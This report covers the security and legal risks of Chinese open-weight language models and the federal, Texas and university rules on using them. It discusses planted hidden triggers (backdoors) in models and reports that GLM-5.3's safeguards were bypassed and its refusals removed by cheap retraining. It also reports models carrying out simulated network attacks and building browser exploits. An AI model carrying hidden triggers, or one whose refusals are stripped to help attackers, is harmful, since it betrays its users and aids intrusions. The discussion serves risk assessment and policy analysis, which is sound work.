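A developer could also plant a behaviour deliberately. For example, it could train a model to write sound code except when the project's files name a particular defence contractor. The model would pass every benchmark, because no benchmark contains the trigger. Testers can't try every possible phrase, and reading the weights doesn't help as reading a program's source code would, because the weights are only billions of numbers. The committees write in their fifth finding that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

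Derivative models make such behaviour harder to trace. In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee point out that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Each product then carries the original's training, with no disclosure of where it came from. Composer 2 is their clearest example. A customer who doesn't know that a product contains Kimi has no reason to test it for anything Moonshot might have put there.

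Running the model offline doesn't fully resolve this worry, because its answers may still end up in software, a published dataset or the results of an experiment. If the DeepSeek model that graded answers for Haseeb and Tahir had a hidden tendency to mark some of them leniently, their published misalignment rates would be wrong, even if the grader had never been connected to the internet.

Defenders of local use can reply that isolation prevents the most harmful things a planted behaviour could do. Without a network or tools, the model can only produce text for the researcher to read, so it could not send data out even if it had a hidden instruction to steal it.

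They can also argue that somebody has to look for such behaviour, that this requires the weights, and that fewer people would be looking if universities gave them up. A person using a hosted service sees only the answers, while a researcher with the weights can run millions of prompts without the developer knowing, examine what happens inside the model and change parts of it to see the effect. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 independently because it had downloaded the weights, and the committees' call for systematic testing of Chinese models depends on people being able to do the same.

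Still, the available methods are seriously limited. Haseeb and Tahir already knew that their models misbehaved, and they could compare each one with the original. Someone who suspects that Qwen itself has a planted behaviour has no clean version to compare it with and does not know which prompt would trigger the behaviour.

There is little public evidence that Chinese developers have planted triggers in their models. In Bot Mutiny's summary, the committees support their fifth finding with the research on insecure code and the hacking ability of Zhipu's newest model, but neither shows a deliberate trigger. This lack of evidence is weak reassurance, since a well-made trigger would be hard to find. Still, it suggests different rules for different uses. The risk is small when a researcher studies the model on an isolated machine, and more serious when other people will rely on its output.

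### Help for hackers

The evidence of danger is clearest for cyberattacks, and it became much stronger during 2026. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to carry it out. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would probably be harder to attack.

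In the same month, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, then the most capable open-weight model for hacking, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer still. In August the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them. Anthropic researchers compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the results:

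| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks built on known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full takeover of a program's execution in open-source software (100 tasks) | 4% | 6% |

GLM-5.2 had scored zero on the second test. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

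GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to prevent such use. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A user with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, at a cost a criminal group could afford. Bot Mutiny reports that retraining cut refusals from about 95% to between 3% and 6% and estimates the cost at $4,400, while Vonk puts it at about $1,200.

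Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and would gain from restrictions on open ones. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking released so far, so the basic finding doesn't depend on Anthropic alone.

How much harm has followed is less clear. By 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, Nathan Lambert could find no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert, who builds open models, took this as a reason not to ban them. The House committees point to South Korea, where intruders broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Both accounts can be true, because they concern different models and victims often take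 months to work out how an attack happened.

Local use makes this risk worse because no hosting company can watch for abuse or close the user's account. But the danger comes from attackers, and a rule that binds universities or federal contractors doesn't take the weights away from them. It might hamper defenders, who can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. A ban on a single developer would not achieve much either, since *Red Lines* (2026), a risk assessment from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and open weights. Whether a ban on all of them could work is a separate legal and practical question.

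### Distillation of American models

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, details the accusation that Chinese developers copied American models. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have sent millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and collected billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used the material to train R1 and V3, and Alibaba used it to improve Qwen.

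American AI companies restrict access from China, so the developers allegedly gained access through cloud providers, resellers that hide the customer's identity, and a grey market of relay services known as "transfer stations". They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. Some requests were designed to draw out a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model to reason.

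The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They object to the scale of the Chinese companies' distillation, its concealment and its breach of the American companies' terms of use. They call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and say that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, but they do not say that the government ordered it.

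The distillation took place before the researcher downloaded the weights, so running them locally neither repeats nor undoes it. It also puts neither her data nor her computer at risk. The argument for a ban on this ground is that it would deter copying, which brings less reward if fewer people adopt the resulting models. A research group that downloads Qwen for free doesn't pay Alibaba directly, but it adds to the model's reputation and to the tools that other people build around it.

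Distillation creates a methodological problem. Researchers might treat a recent Qwen model and Claude as unrelated, and conclude from their similar behaviour that language models in general behave that way. If Qwen learned partly from Claude's answers, the similarity may come from that training instead.

### Commercial dependence

The chairmen compare Chinese models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear the same will happen with AI, and note that some new Chinese model licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

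Usage figures suggest the dependence is real. In October 2026 the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

Local use protects well against a sudden change of terms because, as IANS notes, a downloaded model can stay in use even if the developer changes the conditions for newer versions. Researchers often want an unchanging model anyway, so that others can repeat their experiments. But they still depend on Chinese developers for new models. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, existing work on Qwen could continue, but it would gradually become less relevant to current systems.

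The committees also object that the Chinese military uses these models. A July tender for a cyber training facility of the People's Liberation Army required suppliers to integrate DeepSeek, and another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. These requirements show that the Chinese military finds the models useful, but not that an American laboratory helps it by running the same weights.

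### The risks by route

The table sets out how each risk depends on the route.

| Risk | Developer's app or API | American host | Local use |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data reaches China | Yes | No direct transfer, but the host receives the text | No, if the machine is isolated |
| Censorship and slanted answers | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the researcher can measure them and try to train them out |
| Weak refusals | Yes | Yes, unless the host adds filters | Yes, and the user can remove the refusals altogether |
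| Agent hijacking | Yes, if the agent has tools | Yes, if the agent has tools | Yes, if the agent has tools, but an isolated machine can't send data out |
| Insecure code | Yes | Yes | Yes, once somebody runs the code |
| Hidden behaviour | Possible, and outsiders see only the answers | Possible, and the host can inspect the weights | Possible, but the researcher can inspect the weights and isolate the machine |
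| Cyberattacks by other people | The developer can block abusers | The host can block abusers | Nobody can block abusers |
| Distillation of American models | Already done, and API fees reward the developer | Already done | Already done, and a free download brings the developer no fee |
| Commercial dependence | High, since the developer can change terms or withdraw access | Lower, since another host can offer the same weights | Low for weights already downloaded, but it remains for new models |

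## What do US federal rules in force forbid?

Whether federal rules on Chinese AI apply to a researcher depends on who funds her work or owns her computer. The most important rule is section 1532 of the NDAA for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. It bars DeepSeek's models from Defense Department systems and from work on defence contracts, even when the models run offline. For most other Chinese developers, it forbids nothing until the Secretary of Defense takes a further step, although several published summaries describe it as a ban on all Chinese AI.

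### DeepSeek and everyone else

The text is in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. The text depends on two terms that look alike.

*Covered artificial intelligence* is AI that DeepSeek or High-Flyer developed, including any "successor artificial intelligence". It also includes AI from any organisation that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which High-Flyer holds a stake of at least 20%.

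A *covered artificial intelligence company* is any supplier of AI models or applications that meets one of three conditions:

- It is on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with other export and sanctions lists, or on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the *1260H list*.
- It is domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- The Secretary has determined that one of those countries owns, controls or influences it without adequate safeguards.

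The consequences are very different:

| | Covered artificial intelligence | AI from a covered artificial intelligence company |
|---|---|---|
| Example | DeepSeek's R1 | Alibaba's Qwen |
| Defense Department systems and devices | The Secretary must have it removed within 30 days | The Secretary must consider issuing guidance to remove it |
| Contractors | May not use it to perform a defence contract | May not use it to perform a defence contract if the Secretary issues the guidance |

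The 30-day deadline passed in January 2026. The Secretary could have complied with the law by considering guidance on other Chinese developers and deciding against it. Guidance can cover only AI that the Secretary determines is a national security risk. Once the Secretary issues it, the ban on contractors takes effect automatically, without another vote in Congress.

Several summaries of the law miss the distinction between the two definitions. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a ban on AI systems "domiciled in covered nations". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) similarly extends the ban from DeepSeek and High-Flyer to "systems from covered nations". Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) merges the two definitions, so under its reading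 a contractor would have to avoid every developer based in China. The AGORA editors' summary above the text also mixes the two terms.

The text doesn't support this reading. If the law already banned every Chinese model, Congress would have had no reason to require the Secretary to consider guidance on them, or to add a separate contractor ban that depends on that guidance. Courts generally avoid interpretations that leave part of a statute without effect.

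The Defense Department does not appear to have published any such guidance. It could have instructed its own staff privately, but it could hardly expect contractors to follow a rule they had never seen.

Alibaba clearly qualifies for guidance because the department added it to the 1260H list in June 2026. Before then, its lawyers might have disputed that it is domiciled in China, since its parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Zhipu qualifies because it is on the Entity List. Until the Secretary issues guidance, section 1532 does not stop a defence contractor from using either company's models, although other Pentagon rules may.

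### Local copies and derivative models

The ban covers DeepSeek's AI because of who developed it, regardless of where it runs or where the user's text goes. The department must therefore remove R1 even from a computer that has never been online. A contractor also may not use Amazon's hosted copy of R1 for a defence contract, even though Amazon sends nothing to DeepSeek.

Section 1532 takes its main definition of AI from a 2020 law, which defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions. R1's weights are a file of numbers, so they are arguably not a system until someone loads them. This argument would help only someone who stores R1 and never runs it.

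The Department of Defense must remove DeepSeek's AI from its machines, but contractors are only barred from using it "with respect to the performance of a contract". This means a university with a defence contract can keep DeepSeek's R1 model on its computing cluster and use it for other projects.

It's harder to say how closely the use of a model has to be connected to the contract. Suppose a student uses R1 to label a set of model answers for a privately funded project, and a year later her group reuses the labels in work for the Pentagon. Section 1532 contains no test for cases like this, where nobody ran R1 for the defence contract but the work done under it uses R1's output.

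It is similarly unclear whether the law covers derivative models, which Congress did not mention. The law does cover a "successor," but the successor must also be AI that DeepSeek or High-Flyer developed, which suggests the word means DeepSeek's own later versions. Freshfields expects disputes about how far the word extends.

A compressed copy of R1 is still essentially DeepSeek's work, no matter who compressed it. The same is probably true of a lightly fine-tuned copy, since nearly everything in its weights comes from DeepSeek's training. But DeepSeek could hardly be said to have developed a model that an American laboratory trained from scratch on text that included some of R1's answers. DeepSeek built some of its small distilled models on Meta's Llama, and those are probably under the ban even though Llama is not.

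The Senate's "substantially derived" wording for the fiscal 2027 NDAA suggests that its drafters did not think the existing text clearly covered derivatives.

The part of the definition that covers High-Flyer could also include models unrelated to DeepSeek. Freshfields points to the words "supported by". If High-Flyer gave money to a Chinese university laboratory, the ban might cover that laboratory's models, and an American contractor would have no easy way to find out.

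### The research waiver

The Secretary may waive any of these prohibitions case by case on four grounds. The two that matter to safety researchers are "scientifically valid research" and evaluation, training, testing or other analysis required for national security. The other two are operational military activities, such as counterterrorism, and mission-critical functions.

Congress took the definition of scientifically valid research from the Education Sciences Reform Act of 2002, a law about research on schools. The definition includes basic and applied research with a sound rationale, design and interpretation, so most serious safety experiments would meet it. Tests for hidden behaviour in R1 could also qualify on the second ground.

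Even when the definition is met, the Secretary must determine that the waiver is necessary and then take whatever steps the Secretary considers necessary to reduce the risks. Running the model on an isolated machine would be an obvious precaution. Section 1532 doesn't set out an application procedure or specify which officials may decide on the Secretary's behalf. It also sets no deadline for a reply, and a waiver that takes a year may be of little use to a doctoral student.

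If a team repeated Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment under a defence contract, Section 1532 would require a waiver for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-235B. Those were the two models that reliably showed emergent misalignment.

### Contracts and grants

Section 1532's ban on outside users applies to contractors. Under a contract, the government buys something for its own use, such as software or a study it has specified. Under a grant, it supports work for a public purpose and usually gives the researcher more freedom. Universities receive defence money through both.

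Section 1532 does not mention grants or their recipients. The most natural reading is that a professor with a defence grant may run R1 on the university's computers, unless another condition of the grant forbids it. The Association of American Universities (AAU) seems not to have regarded the section as a university matter. AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* lists about 20 provisions, including one on isolated environments for AI experiments, but omits section 1532. This is weak evidence, since AAU may have overlooked the section.

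A university may also work for the Pentagon as a subcontractor. Section 1532 doesn't mention subcontractors, so the ban would normally reach them through a flow-down clause, which requires the main contractor to include the same terms in its subcontracts. Freshfields expects that companies far down the supply chain will have to certify that they comply. A false certification could expose them to claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who obtain federal money by deception. A cautious main contractor might therefore ask a university for broader promises than the law requires, particularly if its lawyers relied on a summary that describes a ban on all Chinese AI.

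### The Pentagon's other rules, and Alibaba

Alibaba's place on the 1260H list has consequences that do not depend on section 1532. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, sets out its current purchasing rules in *Class Deviation* (Department of War, 2026). Since 30 June 2026, these rules have barred contracting officers from awarding a contract to a listed company operating in the United States or to an entity under its control, with exceptions for components and for contracts that predate the rule. *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that from 2027 the restrictions will also cover listed companies' products and services bought through third parties.

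The injunction in their title applies only to a separate rule, which stops the Pentagon from giving contracts to companies that share a lobbyist with a listed firm. In October a federal judge barred the government from applying this rule to companies for doing business with Alibaba's lobbyists. Alibaba stays on the list while it challenges its inclusion, and it denies any military ties. It has some reason for hope, since the biotechnology firm WuXi AppTec won an injunction in August that blocked its own listing.

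The purchasing rules hardly affect a researcher who downloads Qwen for free, because she awards no contract to Alibaba and buys nothing from it. They matter more to a company that sells the Pentagon software that contains Qwen. From 2027, the company may have to argue about whether free weights count as an Alibaba product and whether the exception for components applies.

Grants come under a different document, the matrix that Department of War officials use to judge the security risks of *fundamental research*, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The version published in March 2026 (Department of War, 2026) rules out defence funding, in the form of "grants, contracts, other transactions or other assistance", for university research in collaboration with an entity on any of 13 government lists, or "using equipment from" such an entity. The lists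 include the 1260H list and the Entity List, so they cover Alibaba and Zhipu. Northwestern University's *Department of War Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* (2026) highlights the phrase about equipment and says the new rules take effect within 60 days of 9 March.

Free model weights would not count as equipment under the general federal rules for grants, which define equipment as tangible property that lasts more than a year and costs more than a set amount, usually $10,000. But the Pentagon may not have had that definition in mind, and its officials decide which projects to fund.

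Downloading a model is also not collaboration in the ordinary sense. The matrix prohibits active collaboration with a listed entity or its employees on the proposed research. If a researcher has published with Alibaba's Qwen team in the past five years, the department would expect measures to reduce the risk, but officials should not reject her proposal merely because of the joint paper.

Universities have read the rule more broadly. Michigan State University's *Updated DoD/DoW §1260H List* (2026) tells researchers with defence funding to move away from listed companies' "technologies, services, and equipment", and names Alibaba among the additions. "Technologies" would ordinarily include Alibaba's Qwen. *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities* (Washburn, 2026), from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, describes restrictions on "goods and services". A researcher at either university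 would be wise to ask the research security office before starting a defence-funded project on Qwen, even though she could make a good argument from the Pentagon's own wording that it is allowed.

Section 1532 forbids the use of DeepSeek on defence contracts, but not Qwen. The rule on fundamental research may cover Qwen, because its developer, Alibaba, is on a government list, but it may not cover DeepSeek. The administration has held off putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, and Michigan State does not name the company among the additions to the 1260H list.

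Switching to an American model does not always avoid restrictions. Washburn also tells researchers with defence funding to stop using Claude, because the Pentagon has prohibited Anthropic's AI on work it pays for. According to Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026), declaring a company a *supply chain risk* goes further than banning its product, because it forces businesses with government ties to separate from the company. A defence-funded group in Nebraska repeating Tagade and colleagues' experiment, which used Qwen and text written by Claude, would face restrictions on both.

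### The intelligence agencies

According to the Congressional Research Service, section 6604 of the same NDAA tells the Director of National Intelligence to create guidelines requiring the removal of DeepSeek and its successors from intelligence agencies' systems and related systems. The section does not cover other Chinese developers. The same summary describes section 1532 incorrectly, so contractors should check the law itself, especially for what counts as a related system.

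Few academics work on such systems. For a university group without an intelligence contract, section 6604 probably changes nothing.

### The Energy Department

The Department of Energy (DOE) affects more scientists because it funds a lot of university research and its national laboratories own some of the country's largest scientific computers. On 28 March 2025, DOE sent its chief information officers a memo on DeepSeek. On 17 April, it directed Battelle Energy Alliance, the contractor that runs Idaho National Laboratory, to carry out the memo's requirements.

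Battelle then passed them on in a letter of 30 April, *Department of Energy Guidance on DeepSeek Flow-Down Requirements* (Wilcox, 2025), that said the directive applied immediately to all of the laboratory's subcontractors and to their own subcontractors. In less than five weeks, a memo to federal IT managers had become a condition for any university group that did a small part of a project for one of the laboratory's suppliers. George Mason University's office for sponsored research has the letter on its website.

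Subcontractors had to report whether anyone had ever installed "DeepSeek or its products" on a DOE laptop, phone, tablet or other asset, or on a device with access to a DOE network. The examples suggest Wilcox was thinking mainly of the app. But downloaded weights are also a DeepSeek product, so a researcher who had put R1 on a DOE machine would have taken a risk by not reporting it.

Wilcox added that personal use of DeepSeek on devices that cannot reach a DOE network is outside the department's purview. A subcontractor's employee can therefore use the app on her own phone at home.

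This leaves a gap for research. A university group might run R1 on its own isolated server as part of a subcontract for the laboratory. The group would have nothing to report, because the server doesn't belong to DOE and can't reach DOE's network. But the exclusion wouldn't protect the group either, because the use isn't personal. The letter refers questions to the Battelle procurement representative named in the contract, and the group would do well to ask.

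The Department of Energy (DOE)'s general AI policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is much more permissive. It dates from 29 December 2025, and the latest version appears to include an administrative change from 28 January 2026. Unless DOE states otherwise, the policy does not apply to recipients of financial assistance such as grants. It also does not apply to anyone who uses generative AI to carry out basic or applied research. The policy does not name DeepSeek or China.

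The policy doesn't cancel the DeepSeek memo, though. DOE says the policy adds to existing rules, and that those rules still apply to its contractors' use of AI. A professor with a DOE grant therefore faces fewer restrictions than a colleague with a subcontract from Idaho, even for the same experiment on the same model.

Staff at DOE sites may also be able to use an open-source model for other purposes, such as drafting reports. If the model falls outside the government's usual security programme for cloud services, a security official can approve it after an equally rigorous assessment. The policy does not rule out Qwen, though an official may well hesitate to approve it.

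DOE has also allowed two national laboratories to study DeepSeek. Its ban therefore left room for authorised research on the model.

### Device bans at other agencies

Most of the other federal bans date from the first weeks after R1's release and apply to agencies' own staff. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which manages the Pentagon's networks, blocked DeepSeek after employees had had access to it for at least two days, according to CDO Magazine. Axios reported that the Navy also banned it. Commerce Department staff received an email, seen by Reuters, telling them not to download or open "any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek" on government equipment. These instructions do not bind university researchers. They have not ended official research either, since the Commerce Department's CAISI later tested DeepSeek's weights.

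In early 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed a broader rule for contractors in the form of a standard clause for AI contracts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, contractors could use only such systems, and foreign components would also be banned. The law firm thinks this might exclude DeepSeek and Qwen, but notes that the draft does not explain when a system meets the definition. Composer 2 would again be a difficult case. In November 2026 the House committees were still recommending that the government bar Chinese models from federal contract work, which suggests that no general ban was in force.

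### Science funding outside defence

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the academic computer science in the United States, so a ban on Chinese weights in its grants would affect far more researchers than section 1532 does. NSF's new policy concerns relationships with companies. Washburn reports that NSF announced it on 8 July 2026 for the fiscal year that began in October, and was already applying parts of it when reviewing some proposals and awards.

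The policy bars researchers from spending NSF money on collaborations with entities on certain government lists. It also bars a project's senior staff from holding a position with such an entity or receiving research support from it while the award lasts.

In Washburn's account, neither part mentions equipment or software. A researcher with an NSF grant who downloads Qwen and fine-tunes it on her university's cluster is not collaborating with Alibaba, and a file that anyone can download is hardly research support. Accepting free computing time or API credits from Alibaba would be riskier, because that looks much more like support for her research.

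Washburn describes no comparable rule at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. She advises researchers with other federal funding to start looking for alternatives to listed companies' equipment, services and software. She also asks them not to buy equipment or services from those companies for shared facilities where federally funded work may take place. A restriction on one grant can therefore affect colleagues who have no federal funding.

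## Which states and universities ban these models, and do the bans cover downloaded weights?

Federal rules mostly depend on who pays for a project or owns the computer, while state bans depend more on who employs the researcher. Texas's rules apply to a professor at a public university even when a private foundation funds her experiment, because she works for a state institution, usually on state-owned equipment. The University of Houston's *Prohibited Technologies*, a page for staff who buy equipment and software, applies the restrictions to purchases from any funding source.

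By August 2025, more than a dozen states had banned DeepSeek on state-owned equipment, according to a university official quoted in The Argonaut's *University of Idaho bans DeepSeek on campus* (2025). Most state orders and campus notices from that year name only DeepSeek. This limits their effect on research because they do not cover Qwen, which Dunivin found to be far more widely used. Texas's ban list, by contrast, now includes most of the large Chinese developers, and one of the state's university systems has decided that the ban on DeepSeek covers downloaded weights.

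### The Texas list

The Texas rules began in December 2022, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies, including public universities, to ban TikTok from their devices and networks. State officials then drew up a list of other banned products and companies, which they can add to without a new law.

The list has two parts. *Covered applications* are social media apps such as TikTok and RedNote, which a 2023 state law bans from government devices. *Prohibited technologies* are a much broader group of hardware and software, including AI. Universities can make research exceptions only for prohibited technologies.

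Texas Governor Greg Abbott added DeepSeek to the state's ban on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the release of R1. Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025) describes a ban on downloading and using "these apps" on state-owned devices and on personal devices used for work. Abbott said he was worried that Chinese apps harvest data.

A year later the state widened the list. In a letter of 20 January 2026, Abbott (2026) put the new Texas Cyber Command in charge of identifying further technologies to ban. Six days later, Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List* (2026) listed 26 additions. Some sell routers, batteries or clothes, but at least eight develop language models: Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

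The printed list in the University of Texas System's employee guidance, *UTS 200 Prohibited Technology*, already includes ByteDance and Tencent but not yet DeepSeek. The two open-weight models that Tagade and colleagues used to study emergent misalignment come from Alibaba and ByteDance, both of which Texas has banned.

### From a listed developer to its weights

If a state bans an app, a researcher can argue that the downloaded model is a different product. That argument is harder when the state bans the developer, because the developer also makes the weights. Texas lists Alibaba, which develops Qwen, so its ban covers Qwen even if the list doesn't name it.

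In February 2025, the Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR), which publishes the list, had not clarified whether the ban included even DeepSeek's open-source model, according to *Updated Prohibited Technology Guidance* (McLarty, 2025). McLarty was deputy chief information security officer of the Texas A&M University System. Because the list applies to "software, applications, and developers", he presumed that the DeepSeek entry covered the company and all its products. He told the System's public universities to prevent people from using the app, the website and the open-source model on System equipment, and to prohibit all three on personal devices during state business.

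McLarty described this as the position "until further notice". Texas A&M University still told researchers on its *Cloud Services and Research* page, last modified in October 2025, that the ban "extends to the local/open-source version as well".

The same reasoning would cover Qwen, because the list also names Alibaba as a developer. The Texas A&M University System's current regulation, *Covered Applications and Prohibited Technologies* (30 June 2026), requires its universities to apply their controls to everything on the state's list, including later additions. It mentions neither Qwen nor model weights, but a researcher at Texas A&M would struggle to explain why DeepSeek's weights are a prohibited product and Alibaba's are not.

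The state's transport department also reads the list broadly. TxDOT's *Prohibited Technologies* (2026) lists developers "whose entire catalogs of products are prohibited", including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. A separate list of banned apps includes Kimi and Z.ai but not Qwen, and the Alibaba apps on it are mainly for shopping and payments. Qwen's omission doesn't help its users much, because the department notes that the list of apps is incomplete. The department's reading doesn't bind universities, but a university lawyer might well find it persuasive.

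There is a reasonable argument against applying the bans to downloaded weights. According to the Texas A&M University System, the rules are aimed mainly at products whose developers might have to give a foreign government the information those products collect. Weights on an offline machine don't collect information for a developer such as Alibaba. However, the regulation also mentions products that pose "a similar risk" to the state's sensitive information and critical infrastructure. More importantly, the universities have to enforce the list as it stands, even if the reason for an entry seems weak in a particular case.

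The University of Texas at Austin's *Prohibited Technology and Covered Applications* lists "DeepSeek (app)", which suggests a narrower ban, but it doesn't mention weights and refers readers to the state for the complete list. Fox Business' *Major Texas university adds Shein to list of banned Chinese companies* reports that, after the 2026 additions, the university confirmed that the state's list also applies to campus Wi-Fi.

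Many academics use the supercomputers of the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). Its July 2026 rules of good conduct require users to run AI workloads on the machines set aside for computation, and hold them responsible for anything their AI agents start (TACC, 2026). The rules don't name a banned model or developer, but this doesn't give researchers permission to run Qwen there, because the state's list applies whether or not a computing guide repeats it. The rules don't prohibit Qwen either, and neither UT Austin nor TACC endorses Texas A&M's interpretation on these pages.

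### Affiliates and derivative models

The Texas list also covers the subsidiaries and affiliates of listed companies. Texas A&M University System's *Prohibited Technology FAQs* gives the example of a software studio that a listed company partly owns. According to a June 2025 training session recorded in Texas A&M University's *Export Controls & Prohibited Technology* (2025), the state had not yet defined "affiliate", and only the System's lawyers could decide whether a company was one. Staff did not have to investigate who owned a supplier, but the university had to act if someone told it that a supplier was connected to a listed company.

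These rules are based on who owns a company, which makes them hard to apply to models derived from another company's model. Anysphere built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi, but that doesn't make Anysphere an affiliate of Moonshot. The ban would cover Composer 2 only if the Kimi weights inside it still counted as a Moonshot product, and the Texas documents don't address that. A lightly fine-tuned copy of Qwen would much more clearly count as an Alibaba product.

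Texas A&M University warned its researchers that a permitted product could be banned if a company on the prohibited list bought its maker. A laboratory could then lose access to a tool in the middle of a project.

### Personal devices and blocked websites

The Texas ban can still apply to a model moved to a personal laptop. Under the Texas A&M University System's regulation, employees may not install or operate prohibited technology on any personal device they use for state business. Reading university email counts as state business, though approving a login request on a phone does not. If the ban covers Qwen, a professor would break it by keeping the weights on the laptop she uses for email, even if she ran the model only as a hobby. She could keep them on a computer she never used for work.

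UT Austin expressly includes research in its definition of university business and applies the rule to staff and student employees. The University of Texas System warns that people who break the rules may have to take extra training, or may lose remote access or their jobs.

Universities also block websites, which does little to stop anyone from getting weights. Texas Woman's University's *Restricted Technologies on TWU Networks* (2026) reports that on 1 April 2026 the university blocked sites associated with the new list, such as Alibaba.com and Tencent.com. Researchers usually download Qwen from Hugging Face, which isn't among the university's examples. A researcher might therefore download the model over the campus network without any warning and wrongly conclude that she was allowed to use it.

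Another Texas law, HB 127, bars public universities from signing or renewing contracts for testing, tutoring or other education software if the software is on a separate list. That list, the Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's *Prohibited Software/Applications/Developers*, includes DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. The law probably doesn't affect a researcher who downloads free weights for an experiment, because she isn't signing a contract for education software.

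Switching to an American open-weight model may still leave Texas A&M researchers facing restrictions. The university's page quotes a separate System rule on AI in research, under which "open-source or public AI tools and platforms should not be used". Taken literally, this could also cover Llama, but the quotation omits the surrounding words, so the full rule may be narrower.

### Getting an exception in Texas

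Texas universities can grant exceptions that let researchers use prohibited technology. The Texas A&M University System allows this when the technology is "critical to the project" and an approved plan protects the university's research, data and networks. The head of the university must personally approve each exception and report it to the Texas Cyber Command.

According to the 2025 training session, applicants for an exception at Texas A&M University had to describe the project, explain why the technology was imperative, name the alternatives they had considered and say in detail why those weren't good enough. They also needed a technology and data management plan, which the university's information security office had to approve. The university would then notify the applicant's dean and department head, as well as the vice president for research. An exception lasted one year, and the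 exempted device could be used only for the approved purpose, on a separate network or one outside the state's control.

Some safety projects could answer the question about alternatives more easily than others. Schreiber and Goldstein could have answered it well, since only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B reliably showed the effect they were studying. Haseeb and Tahir used a small Qwen model to study a general question, and a reviewer might reasonably ask why they couldn't use Llama. They could reply that using Qwen makes their results comparable with earlier studies, but this is a weaker case for calling Qwen critical.

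The System also allows exceptions for developing or implementing information security measures. That arguably covers testing DeepSeek for planted triggers, but probably not studying how bad medical advice spreads through a model.

Other Texas universities have their own conditions:

- University of Houston System's *Prohibited Technologies and Covered Applications* allows research exceptions only on a university device that the researcher uses for nothing but prohibited technologies. This would be practical for a small Qwen model on one workstation. It seems to rule out a shared computing cluster, where a model as large as R1 would normally run.
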